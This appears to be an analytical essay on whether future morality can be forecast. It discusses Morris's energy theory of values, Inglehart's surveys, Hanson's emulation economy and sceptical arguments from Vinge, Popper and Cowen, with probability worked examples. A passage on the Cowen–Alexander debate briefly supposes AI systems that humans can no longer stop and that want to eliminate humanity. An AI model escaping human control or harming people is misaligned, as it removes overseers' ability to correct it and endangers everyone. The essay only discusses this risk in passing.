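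Between foraging and the most productive farming, energy per person rose about sixfold and people came to accept more hierarchy. Energy per person then rose nearly eightfold by the 1970s, but people came to accept less hierarchy. Even a forecaster who foresaw the second increase would have got the direction wrong by expecting it to have the same effect as the first. A simple extrapolation would have worked for violence, because tolerance of it fell both times.

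The forecaster needed a theory of which institutions would make the best use of coal and steam, and nobody had one. Morris accepts this, and says a normal Briton of 300 years ago would have been horrified to hear that wives would go out to work and that nobody could keep slaves. Even in the twentieth century, liberal, communist and fascist governments all relied on fossil fuels but disagreed about how to organise society. Forecasters can use Morris's theory to recognise that a moral trend may break when people change how they get energy, but it is much less useful for predicting what comes next.

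### Wealth, security and forager values

In a 1971 article and then in *The Silent Revolution* (1977), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people give priority to whatever is scarce, and that their basic priorities form in youth and change little afterwards. In his theory, people who grow up with hunger or war put order and economic stability first, while those who grow up safe and prosperous take these for granted and care more about self-expression and having a say, which Inglehart called post-materialist values. If he is right, a society's values should shift decades after it becomes rich, as secure generations replace insecure ones, so researchers could test the theory within a lifetime.

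Inglehart's short survey asks people to pick their two most important goals for their country from a list of four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. Anyone who picks the first two counts as a materialist, and anyone who picks the last two as a post-materialist. In six Western European countries in the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by about four to one, but the groups were roughly equal among people born after the Second World War. Inglehart predicted that the overall gap would close as older people died, and by about 2000 it mostly had. Each generation largely kept its priorities as it aged, so the difference between generations wasn't just youthful idealism. This evidence is better than Morris's in one respect, because Inglehart made the forecast before the change happened.

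The World Values Survey, which Inglehart led for many years, covers far more countries and contains clear exceptions. The United States is much more religious than one would expect from its wealth, and rich countries with Protestant, Catholic and Confucian histories still differ a great deal. When the Soviet Union collapsed, people in several successor states became more concerned with survival. That reversal fits the theory because they had lost much of their income and security.

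The fall in Americans' acceptance of gay relations after 2022 fits less well, because inflation had surged but living standards had not collapsed. Inglehart and Pippa Norris argued in 2017 that growing economic insecurity helps explain support for authoritarian populists, and someone could extend that argument to this case. But if any rise in anxiety counts as lost security, the theory becomes very hard to refute.

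Robin Hanson also gives wealth the main role. In a review of Morris's book, *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, he accepts that competition shaped the values of foragers and farmers, because they were so poor that a small advantage could let one group replace another, and because foraging lasted for thousands of generations and farming for hundreds. Industry has lasted for fewer than a dozen generations, and most people are now rich enough to survive with values that put them at a disadvantage. Industrial societies also have low birth rates, which is odd if their values are adaptations. Morris answers that the long-run effects of low fertility have not appeared yet.

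The interviewer Robert Wiblin put a similar objection to Morris. If Australia stopped women from working, it would become poorer, but probably nobody would invade it. Morris replied that competition can work without invasion, because people can see what their values cost them and copy more successful neighbours. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that people will give up a value once they see its cost, and rich people can more easily afford to keep it.

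Hanson thinks human values have always depended on wealth. Turning foragers into farmers took strong cultural pressure, including fear, religion and conformity, and people feel that pressure less as they get rich. He guesses that people are returning to forager values, at least outside work. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) concludes that people will move back towards farmer culture if they become poor again and face strong competition, as he expects in a world of cheap brain emulations.

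The word "back" describes the change in political values better than the other changes in Morris's table. Industrial societies share the foragers' dislike of rulers, but they tolerate more inequality of wealth, favor more equality between the sexes and condemn violence that foragers accepted. The surveys from the former Soviet Union partly support the idea that poverty reverses the change. People there became more worried about survival, but they did not return to divine kings or slavery.

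Hanson and Inglehart also disagree about timing. Hanson reads the research as showing that the same people change their values as they get richer, which suggests that their values could reverse quickly if they became poorer. Inglehart thought that values form mainly in youth, in which case the full effect of a sudden loss of wealth would take a generation or more to appear.

### Danaher's three intelligences

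Danaher borrows Morris's method but changes the cause. People need intelligence to invent ways of capturing energy in the first place, so he suggests that values in the coming decades will depend on which kind of intelligence a society favours. By intelligence he means the capacity to solve problems across different environments. He draws a triangle with an imaginary society at each corner:

| Society that prizes | Supporting technology | Typical values |
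|---|---|---|
| Individual intelligence | tools, human enhancement | freedom, self-reliance, responsibility |
| Collective intelligence | communication networks | solidarity, cohesion, common ownership |
| Artificial intelligence | AI and robotics | leisure, play, pleasure, abundance |

Real societies fall somewhere inside the triangle. In Danaher's account, people spent most of history balancing the individual against the collective, and only recently have they had to balance machines against both. The model predicts that a society which promotes one of these technologies will drift towards the matching values, and that those values will encourage more of the technology. For example, it predicts that people who leave most of the important thinking to machines will come to value human intelligence less and enjoying what machines produce more. Danaher assumes that humans would remain the main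 objects of moral concern, at least in the short to medium term.

Danaher recommends several ways of studying the causes of moral change, including historical comparisons, psychological experiments and computer models. Natural experiments look most promising for studying the triangle, because communities adopt technologies at different times. He mentions Japan, where people use and accept robots more than in most Western countries. Researchers could survey similar places before and after they begin to rely on AI, and check whether heavier users start to rank self-reliance lower and leisure higher. The earlier survey is important because people who already prize leisure might adopt the technology sooner.

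However, the model does poorly at describing past changes in values. A commenter on the LessWrong review could not see how to represent them as movement within the triangle. For example, a farming kingdom with slaves and a divine ruler doesn't belong near the liberal corner or the one that prizes solidarity and common ownership.

Danaher says the values at each corner protect and reinforce the corresponding form of intelligence, but it isn't obvious how a love of games and idleness would reinforce machine intelligence. People would also need a good share of what the machines produce before they could live this way. Hanson's emulations do nearly all the work too, but he expects them to be poor and to work about twelve hours a day. Danaher calls his own model overly simplistic and admits that it relies on a single technological cause.

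### How much can three stages prove?

Morris's evidence is much stronger for farming than for industry. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and farmers who had no contact with each other developed similar views on rank and gender, which is hard to explain without a common material cause. The industrial revolution happened once, in north-west Europe, and spread largely through colonisation. Morris thinks that what people call Western values are really industrial ones, but there was no separate industrial revolution to test this against, and a transformed future would also be a single case.

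Differences between societies at the same stage make better tests. In the interview, Morris describes African societies with plenty of land and few people, where farmers used hoes and women did nearly half the work in the fields. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, and a commenter on the LessWrong review cites an essay in which Sarah Constantin argues that plough cultures developed more unequal gender roles, which persist today. This supports a material explanation, but it also means that values can long outlast the conditions that produced them, so a forecaster could identify the right cause of a change and still be wrong about its date by centuries.

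Morris describes his stages as ideal types, deliberate simplifications that no real society matches exactly. The book prints responses from four critics, two of whom attacked this approach. Pitetti (2017) reports in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* that the historian Jonathan Spence complained of "a certain blandness" and the lack of any feeling of what life was like. The classicist Richard Seaford argued that classical Athens was too serious an exception to count as a mere qualification of the model. Morris replied that all scholarship is reductionist, and that the issue is how much reduction a problem requires.

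That is a good answer to Spence, since forecasters don't need to know how life felt. Seaford's objection is harder to dismiss. Athens was a farming-age democracy, though only for a privileged group of men, and Morris treats it as a trading city that gained extra energy through commerce. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, finds it unclear how the extra energy would produce more egalitarian values. His simpler explanation is that trading societies reward initiative and free thinking and need laws accountable to citizens. If social organisation matters more than energy, people could replace fossil fuels with nuclear or renewable power and keep their modern values.

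Ranalli also objects that Morris leaves out herding peoples, who prized toughness, loyalty and honour and conquered many farming societies. The novelist Margaret Atwood, another critic in the book, pointed out the same omission.

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow made a broader attack in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), which rejects the whole idea of stages. One of their examples is the nineteenth-century Cheyenne, who lived for most of the year in small bands without chiefs but appointed chiefs with a police force for the autumn bison hunt. In *Stop making sense*, Morris (2022) replies that evolutionary theories can easily accommodate this, because people accepted authority while a large hunt needed coordination and dropped it afterwards. He gives a similar explanation for lavish burials among Ice Age foragers, who lived in unusually good places for ambushing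 mammoth and reindeer.

These replies are plausible, but they change the theory. Hierarchy now depends on whether coordination is worthwhile, so foragers can have hierarchy too. The replies also explain each exception only after critics have raised it. To predict anything, Morris would need a way to tell when coordination is worthwhile without looking at whether people have accepted a chief. In a review, Hanson makes the related complaint that Morris seldom matches particular features of an environment to particular values. Morris does suggest that critics could try to refute him by checking other values, since he studied only hierarchy, equality and violence but expects most others to follow the same pattern.

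### Argument and politics

Critics of material theories often cite the abolition of slavery. Morris calls forced labour functionally necessary to the more productive farming societies, but Ranalli points out that not all of them practised it. Morris bases his explanation on the low returns to extra farm labour, but Ranalli objects that low returns would be a reason to use fewer workers.

Another commenter on the LessWrong review notes that European serfs had gained many rights by the late Middle Ages, and that some places had banned slavery by the twelfth century. Religious campaigners later took about fifty years to turn Britain from a major promoter of slavery into a country that spent heavily on hunting slavers. The commenter thinks abolition helped industry advance, rather than the other way round.

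The reviewer found this partly convincing and proposed a test. If economics matters most, slavery should begin and end at similar points in places with similar economies, even without cultural contact. If ideas matter most, slavery should follow a similar course in places that share ideas but have different economies. Both causes may also have been necessary, since practical benefits cannot help a value spread until somebody has thought of it and persuaded a few others.

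Seaford also objected, on political grounds, that Morris thought competition and efficiency drove all history because they are valued under modern capitalism. Morris dismissed this and put more trust in common sense, by which he meant people's ability to learn from experience. But powerful people can influence which lessons others draw from experience, and a forecaster who ignores this will probably expect values to adapt more smoothly than they will.

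The philosopher Christine Korsgaard insisted on distinguishing the values a society holds from those it should hold, a distinction Morris rejects. For someone forecasting only what values people will hold, the distinction matters only where people's attempts to work out what they should value change what they do value.

### A rich society that does not need workers

Wiblin suggested to Morris that fossil fuels changed values by making people rich enough to spend time on moral questions and to act on the answers. Morris said this was really his own theory, since both explanations start with energy and differ only in the mechanism.

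That may be enough to explain the past, but predictions depend heavily on the mechanism. If equality spread because free and educated workers made countries richer and stronger, it would lose much of its support in a very rich society that no longer needed most people's work. If it spread because prosperity made people secure or gave them time to think, it should last there as long as the prosperity does, provided most people share in it. The history of the industrial countries can't easily separate these explanations, because wealth and the demand for free workers rose together during industrialisation.

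Morris says nobody can tell yet whether democratic or authoritarian governments will make better use of green energy and artificial intelligence. He would not be surprised if people came to imitate China as they once imitated Britain.

Oil monarchies such as Qatar became rich without needing a large class of free and educated citizens to produce the wealth, and they have kept hereditary rule and fairly traditional gender roles. This is some evidence against the idea that wealth is enough to cause moral change. The test is imperfect because these countries have been rich for only a few generations, and religion may explain part of the difference between them and other rich countries.

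## Does radical change make future morality unknowable?

A forecaster in 1700 had no theory of how coal and steam would change morality. Sceptics think that anyone facing a transformed future also lacks such a theory and cannot develop one. Vernor Vinge bases this conclusion on the limits of human minds, and the philosopher Karl Popper based a similar one on the growth of knowledge. A third argument is that people cannot see past their own moral outlook, and Tyler Cowen has made a more general case from the history of technology. These arguments rely on different premises, so one could fail without the others failing.

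### Minds greater than human

Vinge argues that technology will create minds greater than ours, that those minds will then drive events, and that a lesser mind cannot foresee what a much greater one will do. If all three claims are true, nobody today can foresee how such a world will turn out, including what its inhabitants will think right and wrong.

Vinge supports the third premise mostly by analogy, comparing the coming change to the gap between humans and lower animals. He also distinguishes a weakly superhuman mind, which would be like a human mind running much faster, from a strongly superhuman one, which would be better in ways that speed alone could not match. To illustrate the difference, he asks us to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight.

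This distinction limits the argument, because someone who thought a thousand times faster than her neighbours might still want company, status and safety, so ordinary psychology and economics would still apply to her. Only a strongly superhuman mind would be beyond our understanding, and Vinge admits that it is hard to say what such a mind would be like.

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes a discussion of the idea that Hanson organized in 1998. One objection was that humans might understand a greater mind in outline, because they can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds unlike their own. Goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. Another objection was that insects predict people well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly, for example, does well to avoid large animals even though it has no idea what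 humans are planning.

These are good objections to the claim that nothing about a greater mind is predictable, but they help less with predicting its morality. A weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win, without being able to predict the moves, because the weak player knows what the grandmaster is trying to do. Someone forecasting the morality of greater minds is still trying to find out what those minds will want.

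Another participant replied, more promisingly, that people may be able to choose the values of the minds they create. A forecaster could then start from what the makers value. This assumes that the makers succeed and that the values do not change afterwards. Still, a mind's values could be easier to predict than its plans, however intelligent it is.

### Calling it unimaginable and then describing it

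A commenter on Overcoming Bias complained that people call the singularity unimaginable and then list its features. The commenter dismissed the lists as entertaining stories, exaggerated ideas about the near future, or reflections on present worries.

Vinge writes that the new era is too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, but he then suggests some ethics for it. One suggestion is the mathematician I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", under which you treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He also suggests that minds might have rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

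Vinge isn't being inconsistent here, since he doesn't claim that nothing can be predicted. He expects our ideas of good and evil to fail because they assume separate, stable minds that exchange information slowly. If minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, it would often be unclear who had harmed whom, or whether an act was selfish. We can accept this inference without knowing which rules such minds would adopt. The complaint is fair against people who list features without giving reasons, but it doesn't refute someone who derives a feature from a stated condition.

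Defining the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, as some people do, provides no evidence that the future is unknowable. Bostrom (1997), replying to someone who used this definition on a mailing list, pointed out that it makes the occurrence of a singularity depend on the observer. A singularity would not occur for anyone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, even if computing power exploded exactly as expected.

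### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the idea that history follows laws from which we can predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

This argument seems to apply well to morality. Someone in 1900 who could not foresee the contraceptive pill had little chance of foreseeing the changes in sexual morality that followed it. Forecasting the morality of a transformed society would probably depend on foreseeing many more discoveries.

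However, a forecaster can often say what a discovery would make possible without knowing how to make it. For example, one can consider what would happen to slaughterhouses if factories could grow cheap steak, without knowing how to grow it. Some moral changes may not need new ideas. One commenter on Overcoming Bias thought that many of the arguments were already available, and that people were only waiting until following them was cheap and easy.

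Popper thought his argument still allowed some kinds of social prediction. He accepted predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, as in economics, but objected to unconditional prophecies about where history is going. His argument therefore allows if-then scenarios and a good deal of analysis. It is strongest against forecasters who claim to know which conditions will hold.

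Popper also argued that a prediction can change the event it predicts. He called this the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that led Oedipus's parents to abandon him and so helped bring about what it foretold. Danaher accepts this as a problem for all study of the human future.

There is a better reply for forecasts of opinion. Let $x$ be the share of people that a published forecast expects to hold some view, and let $f(x)$ be the share who actually hold it after the public has reacted. The forecast is correct if

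$$f(x) = x$$

Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that at least one published forecast must prove correct if the public's reaction changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose that people dislike following the crowd, and that a forecast of $x$ leads to actual support of $f(x) = 0.9 - 0.5x$. A forecast of 80% then produces support of only 50%, but a forecast of 60% produces support of 60%.

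Public reaction to a forecast can change the outcome, so the forecaster has to predict that reaction too. Nobody knows how to do that for a moral question a century ahead, but a correct forecast is still possible in principle. Most forecasts of future morality have so few readers that this feedback is probably a small source of error compared with other sources.

### Confined to one moral outlook

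Danaher considers the objection that everyone is trapped inside a moral paradigm, which shapes what they can recognise as valuable. If people cannot imagine the moralities outside their paradigm, they cannot predict which one will come next.

The main evidence for this is what philosophers call imaginative resistance. Readers who accept dragons and time travel in a story often refuse to accept a moral claim that they reject in real life. In an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, a narrator says that Giselda was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Most readers conclude that the narrator is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether readers are unable to imagine that such claims are true or merely unwilling to.

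Danaher replies that the variety of moral outlooks in history and art suggests the barrier is not absolute. He also thinks the objection matters less for descriptive predictions, because a forecaster can describe a morality without finding it compelling. Anthropologists and historians routinely do this. Thomas Kuhn, for example, argued that a historian of science can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, without believing in it.

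This seems right, but historians have a large advantage over forecasters because they can read the letters and laboratory notes of people who believed in phlogiston. Danaher suggests taking present values to their logical extremes, for instance by imagining what it would be like to care about all sentient life equally. A commenter on Overcoming Bias similarly imagined intelligent autotrophs (organisms that make their own food, as plants do) who are horrified at eating anything. These examples show that people can imagine some strange moralities, but both exaggerate an existing concern, so they don't show that anyone can imagine a wholly new value.

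Imaginative resistance could also lead people to give too low a probability to an outcome they find repugnant, even when they can describe it well. Researchers could check this by asking supporters and opponents of a practice to forecast its acceptance, then comparing their errors.

### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's reply

Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) argues that no one is good at predicting even the medium-term results of radical technologies. Nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, he says, and nobody at the beginning of the fossil-fuel era had much idea either. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. Cowen was writing about whether AI might destroy humanity, but his argument applies to any consequence of a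 radical technology.

He adds that people who reason about an open future for long enough tend to become pessimists, because destruction is much easier to describe than a coherent new society. Moral forecasts may have the same bias, because it is easier to imagine people giving up privacy than to work out what they might come to value instead.

The historical evidence is weaker than Cowen suggests. Gutenberg's contemporaries had no earlier printing revolution to learn from and almost no social science, so their failure doesn't show that later forecasters must fail too. Ronald Inglehart's forecast about post-materialist values did fairly well over about 25 years. But he was forecasting for countries that were already rich and changing gradually, and Cowen thinks that gradual change is ending.

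The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. In Alexander's example, astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The situation is radically uncertain, but nobody would take that as a reason to relax.

Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejects three candidates. The first is that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the base rate is low. Alexander answers that one could equally count the times a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which gives a base rate close to 100%. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities and so has a 1% chance, but that figure depends on how finely someone divides up the other possibilities. The third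 is that people should treat anything unproven as having no chance at all. Alexander compares this with doctors who said early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence of human-to-human transmission, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander does not discuss Cowen's answer to a very similar objection. Cowen imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane if it were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that the period of stability is ending anyway, so staying on the ground is not an option, and people may as well get something in return for the disruption. This is a better argument than the fallacy, but it doesn't fit well with agnosticism. Cowen also expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably and thinks AI could help with other existential risks, but he cannot foresee these things if nobody can.

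Alexander overcorrects when he says that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about whether the society of 2200 will be mainly egalitarian, mainly hierarchical or neither. These three statements cannot each have a 50% chance, since only one of them can be true. The probability depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities, which was Alexander's own objection to the figure of 1%. Ignorance alone doesn't supply a probability, but it also gives no reason to assume that future people will share our values, which would be the moral version of the fallacy.

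In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argues that people worried about AI need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. By 2026, according to Yglesias (2026) in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Cowen was challenging them to make forecasts that someone could invest in. Yglesias answered that the advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic about the market, and that "buy Nvidia" had paid off well. That is evidence that they foresaw the industry's growth, which is much easier to check than its long-run effects. Moral forecasts would be even harder to test this way, because few share prices depend on what people in 2100 will consider right.

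Cowen also makes a prediction about values. In a post reprinted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on Robert Wright's The God Test* (2026), he expects a transformation in the awe that people display, and worries that it may not go well. He predicts that much of it will really be an argument about relative status. This is a small piece of analysis, because he reasons from a general view of what motivates people rather than extending a trend.

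Alexander had earlier put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. He also gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to its inhabitants, but only a 20% chance that it will also look like utopia to us. So he thinks that if people in 2100 see their world as a utopia, there is about a 50% chance that we would disagree. For example, entertainment could become so effective that people are very happy but have lost important parts of human life.

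These figures are clearer than Cowen's "distant possibility", though not necessarily better supported. Alexander admits that he may be keeping his 20% estimate partly because he is attached to the number. He also gives a 66% chance that the singularity is closely related to the universe being a simulation. If it is, we could predict some events better by knowing what the simulators were thinking than by normal forecasting.

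### No detail, or nothing at all?

Much of this dispute depends on whether the sceptic means that no detail can be predicted or that nothing can. In a mailing-list exchange, Hanson asked whether his forecasts about 2098 were no more accurate than an ancestor's would have been in 1898. His correspondent said they were essentially no more accurate if a singularity came first, because a forecaster could then safely rule out only what broke the laws of physics. Hanson (1998) replied that a forecaster can become more accurate without safely ruling anything out.

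For example, suppose there are ten possible future attitudes to privacy. A forecaster who knows nothing might give each a 10% chance. Another has some evidence for one of them, so she gives it 28% and the other nine 8% each. She rules nothing out, and still thinks the one she ranks highest will probably not prevail. But if her evidence is good, she will be more accurate than the first forecaster over many such questions.

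Broad claims can also be likely when every detailed scenario is unlikely. If there are a hundred possible scenarios, each with a 1% chance, and people slaughter animals for meat in only twenty of them, a forecaster can be 80% confident that this won't happen without knowing which scenario will come true. So Cowen could be right that all the specific scenarios are distant but wrong to conclude that nobody can say much.

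*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) likewise treats predictability as a matter of degree. The future is somewhat predictable if we can rule out even one scenario, or if we have a reason to think one set of probabilities less reasonable than another. That degree of predictability may tell us little about future morality. A society whose members rely on each other's promises will probably have some norm against breaking them, but that leaves almost everything else about its morality open. When someone suggested that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy, Hanson answered that there was a "vast region of predictability" between a toy and the incomprehensible. Most useful claims about future morality would have to fall in that region.

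### When the distant future is easier to predict

Bostrom points out that predictions about the more distant future are not always less reliable. For example, people may be unable to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out but still know that she will have reached her destination after five hours.

This works if many different routes lead to the same place. A simple model shows what it would take in the case of morality. Suppose that the way people live pulls support for some norm towards a level $m$. Support in generation $t$ is $x_t$, a share $r$ of the gap remains after each generation, and random events add an error:

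$$x_{t+1} = m + r\,(x_t - m) + \varepsilon_t$$

A forecaster who knows $m$ and $r$ but is uncertain about support by a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$ will have an uncertainty one generation later of

$$\sigma_{t+1} = \sqrt{r^2\sigma_t^2 + s^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the random events. Say that some upheaval leaves the forecaster uncertain by 30 percentage points, that half the gap closes in each generation, and that $s$ is 5 points. The uncertainty falls to about 16 points after one generation, 9 after two and 6 after four. The fourth generation is easier to predict than the first. If nothing pulls support back, so that $r = 1$, the uncertainty rises instead and reaches about 32 points after four generations.

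So Bostrom's point holds for morality only if something keeps pushing values toward a particular endpoint, the forecaster knows what that endpoint is, and it stays fixed long enough for people to reach it. Competition might push values this way by steadily removing those that do badly. But if technology keeps changing how people live, the endpoint $m$ keeps moving, and waiting longer doesn't make morality easier to predict.

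Bostrom's main example of long-range predictability is cosmology, where physical laws make prediction possible. He also conjectures that, if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, a forecaster may know more about people's capabilities in the distant future than about their capabilities in fifty years. This would help the forecaster predict the material conditions of morality but would not settle the morality itself because, as Bostrom says, having a capability does not mean that people will use it in a particular way, or at all.

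### What a map is worth without probabilities

Danaher can accept much of the sceptical case, since he wants only a map of possible moralities. Such a map can show planners outcomes they had not considered and early signs to look for. If one policy does best in every scenario on the map, they can choose it without knowing which scenario is likely.

Few policies are that good. Suppose someone is writing the rules of a charity meant to last a century. She can restrict it to animal welfare or let future trustees decide how to spend the money. On some scale of value, the restricted charity is worth 10 if later generations care about animals and 0 if they don't, while the flexible one is worth 6 if they do and 4 if they don't. The map lists both outcomes, but it isn't enough to determine which charity she should choose.

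She could choose the option with the better worst case, which is the flexible charity, but that result depends on which scenarios the map includes. If someone adds a scenario in which unrestricted trustees spend the money on something terrible, the restricted charity has the better worst case. Anyone can invent such a scenario, so she has to judge which ones are probable enough to include.

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argued that people can prepare for the future without accurate prediction if they learn from experience, pay attention to the present and build resilient institutions. Bostrom replies that each of these relies on prediction. Experience, for example, helps only if its lessons will still apply. The writer Kevin Kelly recommends on his blog, The Technium, that people give up on reliable prediction, imagine many scenarios and keep their options open. He thinks nineteen out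 of twenty expectations will be wrong but at least one will let people proceed. This is also a forecast, since it assumes that at least one expectation will be close to what happens.

The probabilities can be rough, though. If $p$ is the chance that later generations will care about animals, the two charities are equally good when

$$10p = 6p + 4(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 0.5$. The founder doesn't need to know whether the chance is 60% or 90%, because she should restrict the charity in either case. She only needs good enough reasons to think that it is more than half.

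## What can if-then scenarios tell us?

An if-then scenario gives the founder of the charity the probability of an outcome if some condition holds. To work out how likely the outcome is overall, she also needs to know how likely the condition is. "If a large asteroid lands in the Atlantic, coastal cities will flood" is about as well supported as any claim about the future, but such an impact is so unlikely that hardly anyone should move inland because of it.

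### From a conditional to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.3 chance that competition in some future society will be harsh. If it is, she gives harsh morality a probability of 0.9, and if it isn't, she gives it 0.2. With $C$ for harsh competition and $M$ for harsh morality, the total is

$$P(M) = P(C)\,P(M \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(M \mid \text{not } C)$$

$$P(M) = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

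Her conditional is very reliable, but she should still think harsh morality slightly less likely than not.

More research could improve either part of this forecast. If she became certain about the effects of competition, the 0.9 would rise to 1 and the total to only 0.44. If she learned that harsh competition has a 0.6 chance, not 0.3, the total would rise to 0.62. In this example she would do better to study the condition, though people who write scenarios usually put most of their effort into the consequences.

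They also tend to leave out the 0.2. Without it, the total could be anything from 0.27 to 0.97. We also need it to tell whether the condition makes a difference. If parents will probably love their children whether or not competition is harsh, then "if competition is harsh, parents will love their children" is true, but we learn nothing from it about the effects of competition.

Long scenarios have a further problem. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 0.8 chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

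$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

The ending may be more likely than this, because other routes could lead to it. If it still has a 0.2 chance when at least one step in the chain fails, its total probability is about 0.46.

People, including professionals, often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters at a conference how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability. The invasion made the story easier to believe, but a break in relations along with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

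Hanson has a proposal for dividing up the work. He told the science journalist Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that since nobody knows which disruptive technologies will arrive when, people should define many scenarios, apply theory to each, and set up betting markets to estimate the odds of the technologies. If the future deserves a hundred books of scenarios, he argued, then every scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves one. For scenarios that don't overlap and together cover every possibility, the forecast is then

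$$P(M) = \sum_i P(C_i)\,P(M \mid C_i)$$

This is a good way to organise the problem, but a single book can settle very little of it. If a scenario has a 1% chance of happening, even knowing exactly what would happen in it determines only one percentage point of the total probability.

### From cheap copies to moral attitudes

Hanson's own book, *The Age of Em*, is the fullest example of the method, working out hundreds of consequences from a single condition. An emulation, or em, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each kind of brain cell handles signals, and run the model on a computer. They would not need to know why the brain works, much as a program that imitates an old computer can run old software that nobody understands.

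Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to make and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then applies theories that most specialists accept, and picks the most likely or simplest value for any detail they leave open. Two other assumptions are important for morality. He assumes that people still understand brains too poorly to redesign them beyond a few small tweaks, so ems keep human personalities. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so employers still want ems' labour.

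The first consequence is low wages. As long as an em's wage is higher than the cost of renting the hardware it runs on, someone can profit by making another copy. Each copy adds to the supply of workers and pushes the wage down, until it is close to the hardware cost. Hanson thinks a thousand scanned people and a thousand useful tweaks would create enough competition to bring almost all wages within about a factor of four of that cost.

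Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until most people live near subsistence. The economist Bryan Caplan, who rejects much of the book, wrote on the economics site Econlib that this model has failed for biological humans for centuries but applies well once people can copy minds like software. Governments could prevent the fall in wages by restricting copying everywhere, though Hanson thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

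An em whose wages barely cover its hardware costs cannot afford much leisure, so people who love work have an advantage. Employers also have little reason to copy anyone but the best. Hanson expects copies of about a thousand people to earn most of the wages, and he thinks these people would be as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. Most of their copies would have a subjective age of 50 or more, near the peak of their careers.

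Ems would also think differently about death, because using short-lived copies would save money. At the start of the working day, an em would make a copy of itself, which Hanson calls a spur, to do a task and then end. Nobody has to pay for a spur's rest or leisure, and Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three. He expects ems to see a spur's end as something they choose not to remember, not as a death. Scott Alexander explains in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* how selection would favor this view. At least some people will hold it and volunteer to be copied, while employers will make few copies of people who consider it murder.

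Copying would also make a new kind of crime possible. A thief who stole the data for an em could make copies of it and torture or enslave them. Hanson expects this "mind theft" to cause great moral outrage, and he expects charities to take up the cause.

His predictions about religion and rank depend on the forager and farmer account of values. Because ems are poor, he expects them to care more than we do about honour, order, hierarchy and religion, and less about sharing, travel and variety. He also expects religion to grow because productive people today tend to be religious. Existing religions could continue, but they would have to decide how death and sin apply to copies. He makes an exception for attitudes to sex, which he thinks would stay closer to those of foragers.

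The table separates the support that these predictions get from theory from the support that they get from analogy with humans.

| Prediction | Support from theory | Support from analogy with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Wages near hardware cost | supply and demand, if nobody restricts copying | very little |
| Long hours, pride in work | competition favours hard workers | habits of today's most productive people |
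| Ending a spur is not death | employers copy people who accept it | some able people could sincerely hold this view |
| Mind theft is a grave wrong | ems have a strong interest in preventing it | people feel outrage at threats like this |
| More religion and ritual | very little | poor farmers and productive people today tend to be religious |
| More respect for hierarchy | leaders could run faster and supervise more | poor farmers accepted hierarchy |

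The prediction about spurs is the best supported of the moral predictions, because it holds even if most humans find the practice horrifying, as long as a few talented people don't. Researchers could partly check this now by asking very productive people whether they would accept such an arrangement, although they might answer differently if the choice were real.

The prediction about religion is much weaker. Religion may help people today partly because a congregation provides friends and help with children, and an em surrounded by copies of itself might need neither. The comparison with farmers has a similar problem, because farmers were hungry, sick and afraid of early death as well as poor, whereas Hanson's ems have low wages but need not suffer hunger, illness or pain. If insecurity is what makes people value order and religion, as Ronald Inglehart's theory suggests, ems might not return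 to farmer values.

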